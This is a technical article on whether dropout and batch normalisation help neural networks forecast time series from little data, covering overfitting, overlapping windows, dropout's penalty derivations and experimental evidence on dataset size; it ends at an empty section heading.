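# Dropout and batch normalisation in deep networks, and what the evidence shows for forecasting with little data

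## Forecasting from few observations and why networks overfit

Dropout and batch normalisation are techniques for training neural networks. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and batch normalisation rescales each unit using statistics from the current batch of examples. Both became standard through image recognition in the 2010s and now appear in advice to people who forecast time series such as monthly sales, hourly electricity load or weekly flu cases. Image networks often train on millions of pictures, whereas a shop with ten years of monthly sales has 120 numbers. Whether the techniques would help the shop depends first on what goes wrong when a network trains on so little data.

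### How a network trains, and how it overfits

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function: y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the forecast. This basic design is called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A recurrent network also passes information from one time step to the next, and the best-known kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

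Training starts from random weights. The program draws a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes a loss, usually the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual value. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. *Neural forecasting* (Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Amazon researchers, describes it as the current default.

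Gradient steps can lower the training loss by fitting a pattern that will recur, such as high sales every December, or an accident, such as the one month when a hotel ordered four hundred towels. Overfitting means fitting such accidents, so that error is higher on new data than on the training data. MathWorks' *Detect Issues When Training Model for Time Series Forecasting*, a current software manual, gives the rule of thumb that a network is overfitting if its loss on held-back data exceeds its average training loss by more than 10% at two or more checks in a row.

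In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) fitted eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods separately to each of 1,045 monthly series, which were 81 to 126 months long, holding back the last 18 months of each. On the months used for fitting, the LSTM had an error of 1.84%, against 2.59% for ARIMA and 2.30% for ETS, two standard statistical families with few parameters. On one-step forecasts of the held-back months the order reversed, with errors of 11.67% for the LSTM, 7.19% for ARIMA and 7.12% for ETS. Simply repeating the last value, with a seasonal adjustment, gave an error of 8.58%. The fitting and forecast errors are calculated with different formulas, so the evidence is the reversed ranking, not the difference between the two errors. The result concerns a tiny LSTM, with six units and a fixed 500 passes through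 the data for every series, and a better-tuned network might well have done less badly.

A regulariser is anything in training that lowers error on new data by restraining what the network fits, often making the fit to the training data worse. A training aid makes the training loss fall faster or more reliably, whether or not error on new data improves. The MathWorks manual lists more dropout as a fix for overfitting, and batch normalisation as a fix for gradients that have become too small or too large for useful steps. Benidis and colleagues classify them the same way. CodeSignal's online lesson *Optimizing LSTM Models for Time Series Forecasting with PyTorch* presents both in one list of techniques against overfitting and long training times, so a learner could easily think that each fixes both problems. The difference matters on short series. The LSTM of 2018 had no trouble reducing its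 training error, so it did not need a pure training aid.

### Windows, and how much data they contain

A network needs many examples but a shop has only one series, so the forecaster usually cuts the series into windows. Each window contains a stretch of past values, called the look-back, followed by the values to predict, called the horizon. Each window starts one time step after the previous one, so a series of n values with a look-back of length L and a horizon of length H gives n − L − H + 1 windows.

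With a look-back of 24 months and a horizon of 12, the shop's 120 months give 120 − 24 − 12 + 1 = 85 training windows. But only 3 of these 36-month windows fit into the series without overlapping, and neighbouring windows share 35 of their 36 values. If the towel order fell in month 60, that one chance event appears in 36 of the training windows.

Statisticians have a measure for this sort of double counting. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. The textbook case is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value's distance from the mean is r times the previous value's distance plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have correlation rᵏ. For a long series with variance σ², the variance of the sample mean is

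(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The mean of n independent values has variance σ²/n. If the values instead follow a first-order autoregression with lag-one correlation r, the effective sample size is about n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.9, ten years of monthly data (n = 120) give an estimate of the mean about as precise as one from 120 × 0.1/1.9, or about 6, independent values.

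That figure applies only to the mean. The same 120 values give a fairly precise estimate of r, with a standard error of roughly √((1 − r²)/n), or 0.04. So no single number measures how much data a series contains, and a network with hundreds of weights is estimating something much more complicated than a mean or one coefficient.

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) presents a theory that keeps only windows far enough apart to be nearly independent. At r = 0.8, this reduces about 18,000 windows to about 230. In their experiments, however, strongly correlated series gave better results. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the series, on simulated data with the effective sample size (by the formula above) held at 2,000. The gap between test and training error averaged 0.018 for strongly correlated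 series (r = 0.8) and 0.074 for weakly correlated ones (r = 0.2). But the strongly correlated series needed 18,000 raw values to reach an effective 2,000, while the others needed only 3,000. The formula for the mean therefore probably undercounts the data a predictor can use. The results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviations over twelve runs per condition imply a p-value of around 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than the reported p < 0.001.

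Overlapping windows therefore have some value. *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices* (2026) tested this on simulated data by cutting one fixed training stretch into different numbers of segments, from 180 separate ones to 896 overlapping ones. Forecasts improved as the overlap increased. In *OliO* (2026), which used real data, raising the overlap between windows from 20% to 90% barely changed one network's error on an electricity benchmark, which stayed between 0.343 and 0.344. The time lag between windows changed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. For the shop, the effective number of windows lies somewhere between 3 and 85, and there is no known formula for the exact figure.

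Test windows can overlap too, and the overlap does more damage there because it produces false confidence. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated classifiers scored on windows with 75% overlap. Treating the windows as independent gave false positives 16.9% of the time, and a standard correction for dependence reduced that to 7.2%. Their task was classification, but forecast errors from overlapping windows also share observations.

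### Four kinds of small data

"Little data" covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The shop has one short series, so it can only fit a local model, meaning one fitted to a single series. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, say one likely reason networks did poorly in older forecasting competitions is that single series are usually too short for complex models. They add that even a long series can be short in effect if its behaviour has changed and the early years no longer apply.

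A retailer with a thousand products has many short series and can fit a global model, which shares its weights across all of them. A thousand series like the shop's give 85,000 windows. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) varied the length and number of simulated series and found that global recurrent networks remained competitive even when each series was short. A global recurrent network also won the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. The poor LSTM results of 2018 came from local models and do not apply to this case. Short series are common in such collections. According to *QuitoBench* (2026), half the series in GIFT-Eval, a large current benchmark, have fewer than 200 points. Pretrained forecasting models extend the global approach further by training on huge collections and then forecasting series that were not in the training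 data. *It's TIME* (2026) describes them as having shifted the field away from training on each dataset separately.

A dataset can contain many values but few independent episodes. Nakıp, Çopur and Güzeliş (2020), in *Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases*, forecast Covid-19 cases in 71 countries from data for January to July 2020, much of which covered the same first wave. The MLP's r² (1 is perfect, 0 no better than always guessing the mean) never fell below 0.9 on training data, but on test data it dropped steeply from three days ahead onwards. Linear regression did best at nearly every horizon but also overfitted, with r² above 0.7 in training and below 0 in testing for forecasts beyond 20 days. Nakıp and colleagues split their data at random instead of by date, so even these test scores do not measure how well the models forecast future cases.

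Networks also overfit when the ratio of signal to noise is low. In a random walk, each value is the last value plus unpredictable noise, and share prices come close to this. The best possible forecast is the naïve one, which repeats the last value. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that any model that beats it on such a series has done so by chance. Anything a network fits beyond the last value is noise, so a regulariser can at best push the network back towards the naïve forecast. More data would mainly help to show which models had won by chance. It is hard to tell how close a given dataset is to a random walk because, according to *Benchmarking M-LTSF* (2025), the noise in the standard benchmarks is undocumented.

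### The benchmarks, and how to score a forecast

Studies in this field often reuse the same handful of datasets. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) traces this practice to two forecasting networks from 2021. Informer introduced the ETT series and a standard way of testing on them, and Autoformer added weather, health and finance data. The ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) series record the oil temperature and six load measurements of transformers in two Chinese counties from July 2016 to July 2018. According to *Multi-Modal View Enhanced Large Vision Models for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the hourly versions (ETTh1 and ETTh2) have 17,420 time steps and the quarter-hourly versions (ETTm1 and ETTm2) have 69,680. Forecast horizons are usually 96 to 720 steps.

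Illness, the small dataset, holds weekly US figures on influenza-like illness. *Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) reports that it has 966 weeks of data on seven variables, with 617 training, 74 validation and 170 test windows. Those counts are consistent with a look-back of 36 weeks and a horizon of 24. The training part would then be 676 weeks long, enough for only 11 windows that do not overlap. It covers 13 winters, and the test part covers fewer than four. ETTh1 has the same weakness, but its 8,545 training windows make it less obvious. Those windows all start within about a year, so the training data include each season only once.

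Results on these datasets need some caution. *Fidel-TS* (2025) argues that the datasets are small enough for reported gains to be statistically insignificant. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, worry that a good score on them has become the goal of the research rather than a means of judging forecasts.

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared errors, root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root, expressed in the units of the data, and mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors. Lower is better for all three. MSE penalises a few large errors much more heavily than MAE does, so two models can rank differently depending on the measure. Hewamalage and colleagues' evaluation guide describes an unfair comparison in which researchers report MAE and train only their own model to minimise it.

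The choice of test period matters at least as much. With a fixed origin, the forecaster trains on everything up to one date and tests on what follows. A single series then gives only one forecast per step ahead, so one unusual Christmas can distort the result. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several cut-off dates, training only on the data before each. The shop could train on months 1–84 and forecast months 85–96, then train on 1–96 and forecast 97–108, then train on 1–108 and forecast 109–120. This gives three test years, but the first leaves only 49 training windows. The training period can grow, as it does here, or keep a fixed length and slide forward. Most practitioners let it grow when series are short, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025). Information can still leak from the future, for instance if the forecaster rescales the whole series by its overall mean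 before splitting it.

### The argument for using both techniques

Advice to forecasters seldom sets out the full case for dropout and batch normalisation. Put together from its usual parts, it goes like this:

1. Networks overfit short series.
2. Dropout and batch normalisation reduce overfitting.
3. What holds for images and text holds for forecasting.
4. So forecasters with little data should use both.

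The evidence that networks overfit when they have few observations is decent for a local network trained on one short series, and much thinner for global models. Dropout and batch normalisation are both said to reduce overfitting, although manuals class dropout as a regulariser and batch normalisation as a training aid. Whether reducing overfitting this way improves forecasts is harder to establish, because windows overlap and the future may not resemble the past. Even if each technique helps alone, that would not justify using both, because they may interfere with each other and a smaller model might work better than both.

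## What dropout does and why it regularises

### The algorithm and its first results

Dropout changes the training step in one place: it multiplies the outputs of a layer by random numbers. The forecaster chooses which layers to treat and sets a dropout rate p, the probability of switching a unit off. A training step then goes like this:

1. For each example in the batch and each unit in the chosen layers, draw a 0 with probability p or a 1 with probability 1 − p. These draws form the mask.
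2. Multiply each unit's output by its draw, divide by 1 − p, and pass the result to the next layer.
3. Compute the loss and its gradients through this thinned network. A dropped unit adds nothing to the forecast, and its weights receive no gradient from that example.
4. Average the gradients over the batch, update the weights, and draw new masks for the next step.

When the trained network makes a forecast, every unit is on and there is no rescaling. (Recurrent networks raise a further question, whether to draw a new mask at every time step.)

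Dividing by 1 − p keeps the next layer's average input the same in training as in use. With p = 0.5, for example, a unit whose output is 3 passes on either 0 or 6, which average 3. The original version instead multiplied the outgoing weights by 1 − p after training. The two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. Several of the original papers use p for the probability of keeping a unit, but all rates below are probabilities of dropping one.

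Dropout masks are on during training and off during validation, so the two losses are not comparable. The logged training loss is too high, sometimes higher than the validation loss. The MathWorks rule of thumb, which treats a validation loss 10% above the training loss as a sign of overfitting, can therefore miss overfitting in a network with dropout. Recomputing the training loss with the masks off makes the two losses comparable.

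Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012). They first tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The best published result for a plain network was 160 test errors. Dropping half the hidden units at each step and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights gave about 130 errors, and dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well gave about 110. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout in a single layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%, a record at the time. However, the group had picked the architecture that did best with dropout, which put the version without it at some disadvantage.

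Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, extended the tests to more image sets, speech, text and genetics, and found that dropout helped on every one. On photographs of house numbers, dropout in the last few layers reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.02%, and dropout in every layer reduced it to 2.55%. Their best-known result is from the 2012 ImageNet competition, which a convolutional network with dropout won. Its top five predictions omitted the correct label about 16% of the time, against about 26% for the best methods built on standard vision features. Dropout accounts for an unknown part of that ten-point gap, since the network also differed from those methods in nearly every other way.

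Srivastava and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one MNIST network with several regularisers, each tuned on validation data. Adding dropout reduced the error from 1.62% to 1.25% when the network used a penalty on squared weights, and from 1.35% to 1.05% when it used the cap on weights.

Srivastava and colleagues report that a network with dropout typically takes two to three times as long to train. They also advise making the network wider, with at least n/(1 − p) units if n units are best without dropout. If a forecaster adds dropout at p = 0.5 to a network with six units, the size of the LSTM in the 2018 comparison, an average of three units remain active at each training step.

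### A linear model with dropout on its inputs

The effect of the masks on the fitted weights is easiest to see in a model with no hidden layers. Let the forecast for training example i be Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ might be the sales figure j months earlier. Dropout on the inputs replaces xᵢⱼ with sᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Each sᵢⱼ has mean 1 and variance 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

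The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The mean of the error yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼsᵢⱼxᵢⱼ is the ordinary error, without dropout. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the separate terms, because the draws are independent. Adding up over all examples gives

expected loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary squared loss. The second penalises large weights and is, on average, all that dropout adds to the loss. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same formula and note its similarity to ridge regression, a much older method that adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the loss for some fixed λ.

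The two penalties behave differently as data accumulate. Dropout's penalty contains a sum over examples, just as the ordinary loss does. Doubling the data doubles both terms and leaves the balance between them unchanged. With ridge regression the data double only the first term, so a fixed λ matters less and less. A fixed p therefore shrinks the weights as hard with 10,000 windows as with 85, even though the larger dataset needs much less restraint. (Weight decay in neural-network software usually goes with the average loss per example, not the sum, and a fixed setting of it does not fade either.)

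Ridge and dropout also respond differently to the scale of the inputs. Recording sales in thousands of euros instead of euros changes a ridge fit but not a dropout fit, since wⱼ²xᵢⱼ² stays the same. But xᵢⱼ² measures distance from zero, not from the average, which matters for a series with a high level. Suppose sales vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and the value to predict always equals the last value, so the correct weight on the lag is 1. The model has one lag and a constant, with dropout applied only to the lag. At p = 0.5, the weight that minimises the expected loss is about 0.0001, so the forecast stays very close to 1,000. Subtracting the mean first raises the weight to 0.5, which is still half the correct value.

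### A forecast from repeated lags

Forecasting inputs tend to be redundant, because neighbouring months have similar values. In the extreme case, the model's k inputs are lagged values that all equal x, and the target is also x. Without dropout, any weights that sum to 1 give a perfect forecast.

With dropout, write c = p/(1 − p) and W for the sum of the weights. The expected loss on one example is x²(1 − W)² + c x² Σⱼ wⱼ². For a given sum W, the penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal, at W/k each, which makes the loss x²[(1 − W)² + cW²/k]. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

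W = k/(k + c).

| Identical lags (k) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With two lags and p = 0.5, the model predicts only two thirds of the correct deviation from the mean. If sales have been 90 above their mean for months, it predicts 60 above, and more training data will not correct this. With 24 lags, it predicts 96% of the correct deviation, because the remaining inputs compensate for the dropped ones.

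In real series, lags are correlated but not identical, and dropout then also moves weight to the wrong lags. Take the first-order autoregressive series from the previous section, with r = 0.9. The best forecast puts a weight of 0.9 on the last value and none on the one before. With these two lags as inputs, unlimited data and p = 0.5, dropout leads to weights of 0.34 and 0.25, and the mean squared error is 66% above the best possible. At p = 0.1 the weights are 0.64 and 0.21, and the excess is only 7%. With unlimited data there is nothing to overfit, so dropout only adds error. On a short series the estimated weights are noisy, and shrinking them may remove more error than it adds. Experiments are needed to show whether this balance really shifts with the amount of data.

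This calculation applies to dropout on the inputs of a linear model. Dropout at p = 0.5 may flatten forecasts less when applied to a hidden layer, where many units can carry the same signal and the effective k may be large. Consistent with this, the 2014 guidelines recommend dropping up to half of the hidden units but only about a fifth of real-valued inputs, such as image patches or speech frames.

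### Averaging many networks, and co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues offered two explanations of dropout that don't involve a penalty. One is that dropout trains many networks and averages them. A network with n units that can each be on or off contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and each training step updates a few of them. The full network used for forecasting then approximates their average. They compare this with bagging, which fits many models to random subsets of the data and averages their predictions.

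One pass through the full network is a good approximation to averaging the predictions of many randomly thinned networks. When Srivastava and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, they had to average about 50 thinned networks to match the single pass. Averaging more than that was slightly better, by well under one standard deviation.

It is less clear that averaging explains the gain. Hinton and colleagues prove that, for regression with linear outputs, the full network's squared error is always lower than the average squared error of its thinned networks. The proof does not compare the full network with one trained without dropout, which is the comparison a forecaster needs. Dropout also does not need to remove units. Srivastava and colleagues tried multiplying each output by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). This noise almost never switches a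 unit off, so there are no thinned networks to average. Yet over ten runs the error was 0.95% on MNIST, against 1.08% with ordinary dropout, and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The penalty account predicts similar results, because in the linear derivation only the mean and variance of the noise matter, and these are the same in both versions.

The other explanation is that dropout reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training each unit adjusts to the others, so one unit may come to correct another's mistakes in a way that works only on the training data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in many combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts, especially when conditions change. The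 point about changing conditions may appeal to forecasters, but this is only an analogy.

In the lag example, where the two lags are identical in the training data, weights of 50 and −49 fit that data perfectly. But if the first lag is 1 higher than the second in a new month, the forecast jumps by 50. Dropout greatly increases the training loss for these weights, because removing either lag ruins the forecast, and so it pushes the two weights towards equality. In a linear model, preventing co-adaptation is therefore the same as penalising large weights.

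The direct evidence that dropout breaks up co-adaptations in deep networks is mostly visual. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce MNIST digits, one with dropout and one without. The pattern each unit responded to looked meaningless on its own in the network without dropout, while many units in the other network responded to strokes, edges and spots. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is probably the main reason for its success. However, the two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test data, so the more recognisable patterns did not come with better generalisation in this experiment.

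### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference also averages over models, but it weights each one by its prior plausibility and how well it fits the data, whereas dropout gives all its thinned networks equal weight. Srivastava and colleagues call the Bayesian weighting the more correct approach, and it did better on a small genetics dataset. A network with early stopping scored 440 bits, one with dropout 567 and a Bayesian network 623 (higher is better), so dropout closed about two thirds of the gap between early stopping and the Bayesian network.

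In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. This led to a practical method called Monte Carlo dropout. The forecaster keeps dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network perhaps a hundred times, and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The method is attractive to anyone who needs prediction intervals because it requires no change to the training.

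A common objection is that this spread, unlike that of a Bayesian posterior, need not shrink as training examples accumulate. The lag example shows this. Suppose 24 identical lags all stand 100 above the mean and p = 0.5. Each fitted weight is 0.04, and predictions made with random masks average 96 above the mean, with a standard deviation of about 20. The value to predict is always exactly 100 above the mean, so there is no real uncertainty, yet a million more training examples would leave the standard deviation at 20. At p = 0.1 it would be about 7. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the number of redundant inputs.

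A forecaster can choose p so that the intervals cover the right share of held-back values. The intervals may then be useful, but their width comes from that calibration and is not evidence that the masks represent uncertainty about the weights. In the linear case, the Bayesian reading also adds little to the explanation of why dropout regularises, because the penalty already explains the fitted weights.

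### Separating the penalty from the noise

With hidden layers the exact derivation no longer applies, but an approximation does. Stefan Wager and colleagues had described dropout in simpler models as an adaptive regulariser, one whose strength depends on the data. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended this kind of analysis to deep networks. If hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j and ℓ is the loss on one example, the penalty is approximately

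½ × p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ hⱼ² × ∂²ℓ/∂hⱼ².

The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves when the unit's output changes. For a linear model with squared error, it equals 2wⱼ², which yields the earlier formula. In a deep network, dropout therefore favours weights for which small disturbances inside the network hardly affect the loss.

Wei and colleagues call this the explicit effect, and they suspected there was also an implicit one. The penalty describes the average over all masks, but each training step uses one random mask per example, so the updates vary randomly around the average. To measure the effect of this noise, they drew k masks for each example and updated the weights using the average of the k gradients. This leaves the expected loss, and therefore the penalty, unchanged but divides the variance of the mask noise by k.

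They trained LSTMs with a dropout rate of 0.4 to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a text collection of about 890,000 words and symbols. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. A model that guesses evenly among 100 words has a perplexity of 100.

| Training method | Perplexity on validation data |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.2 |
| Best penalty on squared weights | 112.0 |
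| Dropout, 1 mask per example | 73.8 |
| Dropout, average of 8 masks | 83.8 |
| Dropout, average of 32 masks | 89.1 |
| Approximate penalty alone | 84.5 |
| Approximate penalty plus artificial noise | 73.0 |

Averaging 32 masks removes nearly all the noise and keeps about two thirds of dropout's improvement, so the penalty accounts for roughly that much and the noise for the rest. Wei and colleagues also averaged eight masks and then added artificial noise with approximately the variance that averaging had removed. Perplexity went back down to 74.5. This is good evidence that the noise itself helps, because removing it made perplexity worse and restoring it made perplexity better. On WikiText-2, a collection about twice the size, 32 masks kept 87% of the improvement. On WikiText-103, with 103 million words and symbols, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) did no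 worse with four masks than with one, so the noise contributed nothing there, although dropout as a whole still reduced perplexity from 29.5 to 23.4.

Wei and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether dropout's results on text carry over to forecasting. A language model assigns a probability to every word, and the curvature of its loss is greatest for words whose probability is far from both 0 and 1, so the dropout penalty falls mainly on those words. When they changed the penalty to treat all words alike, perplexity rose from 84.5 to 108.8, hardly better than with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Squared error has the same curvature whatever the forecast, so a network that minimises MSE gets no such weighting. Dropout may still help that network, but it would lack one of the effects that make it work on text. A network that forecasts a whole probability distribution would be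 closer to the language case.

### Flatter minima

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, studied networks trained on squared error with dropout only in the last hidden layer. The penalty is then exact again and has the same form as in the linear model, with the last hidden units in place of the inputs. They call this penalty implicit, whereas Wei and colleagues call it explicit. A second term, proportional to the learning rate, penalises large gradients and so includes the effect of the mask noise.

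They separated the two terms on the first 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with 1,000 hidden units. Without dropout, its test accuracy was 79%. Dropout raised this to over 88%, as did adding the penalty to the loss and training without masks. The gradient term alone improved accuracy only marginally. The noise played a smaller role here than on Penn Treebank, but the tasks and networks are too different for the two findings to contradict each other, and in both the penalty accounts for most of dropout's benefit.

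Zhang and Xu then found that the penalty favours flat solutions, where the training loss stays low when the weights move a little. Earlier research had linked flatness to better generalisation. When they moved the trained weights in random directions, the loss rose more slowly in networks trained with dropout. They also proved that following the penalty reduces a standard measure of sharpness in a network with one hidden layer that already fits the training data perfectly.

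The networks with dropout were also more accurate, scoring 98.7% on MNIST against 98.1% without it, and 54.7% against 34.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 gap is probably not typical, because Zhang and Xu computed every gradient on the full training set. This removes the noise that small batches normally add, so the network without dropout had less regularisation than usual.

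Zhang and Xu also observed that dropout makes the incoming weights of many hidden units line up in a few directions, so a wide network acts like a much narrower one. Flatness may be a by-product of this effect, which they call condensation. It follows the same logic as the repeated lags, because the penalty is lowest when units that must add up to a given output contribute equally. In one test, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to learn a curve produced by a network with two. It generalised well with dropout from little more than six data points (the small network has six free parameters), but badly without it. Training with batches of two examples added plenty of noise but produced no clear condensation, so not every kind of noise causes it. None of their experiments produces either flatness or simplicity without the other, so it remains open which of the two improves the test results.

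### Very wide and very narrow networks

In the lag example, the shrinkage fades as k grows because c/k goes to zero. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) proved a related result in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, whose output is the average of n hidden units, and worked out the effect of dropout as n goes to infinity.

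As the network widens, the penalty remains only if the average number of active units stays fixed, for example at ten out of 1,000 and then ten out of 10,000. Dropout divides the active units' outputs by 1 − p, so their updates grow in proportion to the width n, and the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n to compensate. Chizat and colleagues consider such learning rates impractical. They suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss instead of using dropout masks.

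At ordinary learning rates and dropout rates, the penalty vanishes in the limit, and dropout instead thins the gradient at random. This is equivalent to running the full network, computing the ordinary gradient, and updating only a random share 1 − p of the hidden units, with each update multiplied by 1/(1 − p). This may help because some units can take larger steps than the curvature of the loss would normally allow, while the loss still falls as long as the average step is moderate.

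In one experiment, a network with 4,000 hidden units learned to tell two MNIST digits apart. Masking only the gradient did almost as well as full dropout. Also masking the forward pass, but with different masks, gave no improvement and sometimes did harm. Full dropout uses the same masks in both passes, which creates the penalty. Its slight advantage means the penalty still made a small difference at a width of 4,000.

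Zhang and Xu found that the penalty dominated at a width of 1,000, so width alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. The scale of the weights probably matters more. In the network of Chizat and colleagues, each of the n units supplies about 1/n of the output, so the squares of these contributions add up to only about 1/n. Under the most common ways of setting initial weights, each contribution is closer to 1/√n, and the sum of the squares does not shrink with width. The theorem is therefore a reason not to attribute all of dropout's effect in large networks to the penalty, but it does not show that the penalty is negligible in every wide network that people train.

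A forecaster with one short series has the opposite problem, because dropout can weaken the signal too much in a small network. If all six units of a hidden layer carry the same signal, p = 0.5 shrinks their joint contribution to 6/7 of the right value. Dropout can also remove every unit in a layer, which cuts every path from input to output, so the forecast no longer depends on the data. With three hidden layers of four units each and p = 0.5, this happens on 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%, of training passes. With a single hidden layer of 32 units, the chance is about one in four billion. In *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, Devlin and Sanders (2025) prove that such breaks become almost certain in very deep networks unless the width grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the depth. They leave open whether networks in practical use are ever narrow enough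 for this to matter.

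## Whether dropout helps more when data are fewer

Dropout doesn't necessarily help most on the smallest datasets, although advice on short series is often based on the assumption that less data calls for more dropout. The linear model in the previous section gives this assumption some support, because a fixed dropout rate shrinks the weights as much on a large dataset as on a small one, although the large one needs less shrinkage. But a network with very few examples may memorise them despite the masks, or the examples may contain too little of the pattern for any regulariser to recover. Researchers have tested how dropout's benefit changes with dataset size mainly on images, text and simulated data.

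### Shrinking an image dataset

Srivastava and colleagues trained one MNIST network, with about 4 million weights, on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. They trained it both without dropout and with dropout rates of 0.5 on the hidden units and 0.2 on the inputs. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. On larger subsets the gain grew, reached a peak and then declined. Their explanation is that a network this large can memorise a few hundred images despite the noise, while with tens of thousands it overfits much less even without dropout. They kept the network and the rates the same, so dropout might still have helped on 100 images with a smaller network or a different rate.

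The genetics dataset on which dropout beat early stopping but lost to a Bayesian network falls in the middle of this range, with 3,665 examples of 1,014 features each. Dropout also beat two simpler methods that first compressed the features, scoring 567 bits against 487 for a support vector machine and 463 for regression. The dropout network had two layers of 1,024 units each, while the Bayesian network had a few tens of units. So dropout made a very large network usable on a few thousand examples, but a small network with a better averaging method scored higher. Srivastava and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks are slow to train and hard to scale up, which would matter much less with 120 monthly values.

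Across tasks, the number of training examples is a poor predictor of how much dropout helps. On a collection of news articles with over 200,000 training examples, dropout reduced the error only from 31.05% to 29.62%, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too big for serious overfitting. But dropout removed a third of the errors on the house-number dataset, which had about 600,000 training images.

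Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, found that dropout improved accuracy even on the smallest subsets. They trained convolutional networks on 10 to 1,280 images per class from CIFAR-10, the house numbers and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), which each have ten classes. They used dropout only in the last layer and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points, from raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.7 in their largest plain network, which had about 400,000 weights.

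| Images per class | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On house-number images, the gain from dropout peaks at 40 images per class and then declines, much as on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gain is smallest with the fewest images and largest with the most, and on Fashion-MNIST it is small throughout. The subsets were the same size in all three cases, so size alone can't explain these patterns.

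The results for the smallest subsets probably conflict less with the 2014 experiment than they appear to. Fashion-MNIST is the dataset most like MNIST, and a gain of 1.4 points would be hard to see on the 2014 chart, where the error axis runs from 0 to 30%. The 2014 network also had ten times as many weights and used dropout in every layer.

Brigato and Iocchi recorded the best test accuracy each run reached at any point, which hides any accuracy lost by training too long. Networks without dropout probably lost more accuracy this way, so the table may understate how much dropout helps someone who trains for a fixed time. Brigato and Iocchi also made 400 passes through the data with 10 images per class but only 50 with 1,280, so the number of passes changed along with the size of the dataset.

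### Larger datasets, and dropout against underfitting

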